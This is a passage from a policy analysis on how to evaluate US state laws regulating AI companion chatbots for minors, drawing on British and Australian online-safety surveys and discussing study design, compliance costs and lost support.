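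Suppose an app refers 60 percent of suicidal test users to a crisis line in both Oregon and Texas. After Oregon's law takes effect, the figure rises to 80 percent in Oregon and 75 percent in Texas, which has no such law. Comparing the two rises would attribute 5 percentage points (20 minus 15) to the law. That is correct if the app was improving everywhere anyway. But if the company rewrote its crisis protocol because of Oregon's law and used it nationwide to save effort, the law caused the whole 20-point rise, and the comparison misses three-quarters of its effect.

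This problem is probably worst for large products such as ChatGPT, because one nationwide version is simpler to maintain than a separate one for each state. State comparisons will work better for features that operators have a reason to confine to one state, such as California's two-hour limit. Close start dates also make the laws harder to evaluate. New York's 2025 law and SB 243 started eight weeks apart, and nine laws starting in one year will leave little time to see the effect of each.

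The laws also differ, so a study that treats them as a single policy would average the effects of different rules. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that Connecticut and Rhode Island extend their crisis rules to violence against others, while Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. Reminder intervals vary too. Researchers should compare states on one duty at a time.

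The strongest evidence would come from randomising which accounts get a feature first. An operator could give a new feature to a randomly chosen half of its teenage accounts in March and to the other half in June, then compare the two groups in the months between. Because the groups are chosen at random, a new model or a lawsuit would affect both equally.

No operator should withhold a crisis referral for the sake of an experiment. But many rules involve choices that nobody can yet justify with evidence, such as whether a session should last one hour or two, or what a chatbot should ask after a user refuses help. In California, an operator could introduce the new default settings in stages before July 2027, when they become compulsory for every child. After that, it could randomise details that the law leaves open. An ethics board should approve each experiment, and parents should know about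 it.

Such a trial measures the effect of a feature, which may differ from the effect of the law. A time limit might reduce teenagers' use of one app while they spend that time on another, and the first company's records would not show the switch. Because the operator also has an interest in the result, a legislature could require companies to register experiments in advance and let outside researchers analyse the data, so that companies cannot hide unfavourable results.

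### What Britain and Australia found

Britain and Australia surveyed children shortly before their online-safety rules began and again a few months later. No American state has done the same for chatbot rules. The British and Australian rules mainly concern social media, so the findings are more useful as a guide to method than as a prediction for chatbots.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
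| Britain: social media users aged 8–17 asked to prove their age | 41% | 51% |
| Britain: children aged 11–17 who recalled seeing any listed harmful content in four weeks | 70% | 73% |
| Britain: children aged 11–17 who recalled seeing the most harmful kinds | 30% | 31% |
| Britain: children aged 11–17 who saw something inappropriate that upset them | 29% | 24% |
| Australia: children aged 10–15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
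| Australia: children aged 10–15 who used a restricted platform in four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Companies in Britain did more to check users' ages. Among children asked to prove their age, the share who encountered a method stronger than self-declaration rose from 25 to 43 percent, according to Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports that companies carried out more than 69 million age checks across 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

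Overall exposure to harmful content barely changed, rising from 70 to 73 percent. Recalled exposure to the most harmful kinds rose from 35 to 42 percent on TikTok but fell from 32 to 25 percent on YouTube. A government could call the same survey a success by quoting the fall in upsetting content from 29 to 24 percent, or a failure by quoting the rise in overall exposure. Regulators should therefore name their main measure before they collect any results.

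The survey could also have missed a real improvement. Ofcom took its second measurement only about four months after the duties began, and it relied on children's memories. Publicity about online harm might have made them more willing to report it. The rules covered every child in Britain, so there was no comparison group. Ofcom also tracks the apps and websites that children aged eight to 14 visit (*Children's Passive Online Measurement*, 2025). That avoids relying on memory, but a record that a girl spent 40 minutes on a companion app does not show what the app told her.

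For *Early days, early insights* (2026), Australia's regulator, eSafety, recruited 4,121 children and their parents before the country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s began, then questioned some of them again three months after it started. The results show that companies' figures can differ widely from children's experience. Platforms removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts, which suggested near-total compliance, but among 803 children aged 10 to 15, the share with an account fell by only a fifth. In a separate survey of 898 parents, reported by SBS, about seven in ten children who had previously used social media still had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok.

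The evaluation found little or no change in children's well-being. Half of the children who still had accounts said that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. The ban had mostly not been applied to them, so it could not have changed their well-being, and the result does not show that bans are ineffective. eSafety also concludes that the conditions for judging the policy's effects do not yet exist. Measuring well-being alone would not have distinguished a bad policy from one that companies had not carried out.

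Asking about side effects was also useful. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent, which suggests that some children had begun to hide it. Children used messaging apps and online games more often, but the number using AI chatbots did not rise noticeably (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*).

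An American state could copy most of this design. It would recruit a few thousand teenagers before a chatbot law takes effect, ask them about every chatbot they use, and survey them again after three months, a year and two years. Unlike Australia, it could also recruit a comparison group in a state without such a law. Ofcom found that 11 percent of British children who had used AI had used it as someone to talk to or as a friend, so a survey of all teenagers would include relatively few heavy companion users. The state should deliberately recruit more of them, because they are the people the law is meant to help.

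### What the rules cost

An evaluation should measure which products disappear, what companies spend, and what users lose, as well as reductions in harm. Counting only the reductions makes restrictions look better than they are.

There is no public count of chatbots that operators have withdrawn because of a law. Character.AI's decision on under-18s is the clearest withdrawal of a service so far, but it came amid lawsuits as well as new laws. A regulator could easily collect better evidence by listing the companion apps available in its state's app stores before a law takes effect, checking the list again six months later, and comparing the changes with those in another state. It should also test the apps, to distinguish the successful removal of chatbots that encouraged self-harm from the unwanted loss of careful ones whose operators could not afford a lawyer.

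Trade groups have offered little data to support their claim that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, and the best official evidence on costs covers only one duty, age checks. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* found that the direct costs of these checks are "not prohibitively high", though it warned that some systems may have failed to identify large numbers of children. That finding leaves out spending on legal advice and testing, and the loss of users who abandon an app rather than show their face to a camera. A state could find out which duties to simplify by asking a sample of operators of different sizes to record their spending on each duty for a year.

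The loss of support is the hardest harm to detect, because people who stop using a chatbot do not file incident reports. Products also vary greatly in the support they give. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found meaningful benefits from chatbots that clinicians had designed for the purpose, but serious weaknesses in general chatbots and in mental health apps that had not been clinically tested. A law that drove all three kinds of product off the market would remove the clinician-designed chatbots, which are the most useful, along with the most dangerous products.

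Whether a restriction leaves users better off depends on what they do instead. A lonely 15-year-old who loses her companion app might talk to her sister, find a worse app or talk to nobody. Evaluators should follow teenagers who leave an app as well as those who stay, and ask both groups whom they last told about a serious problem.
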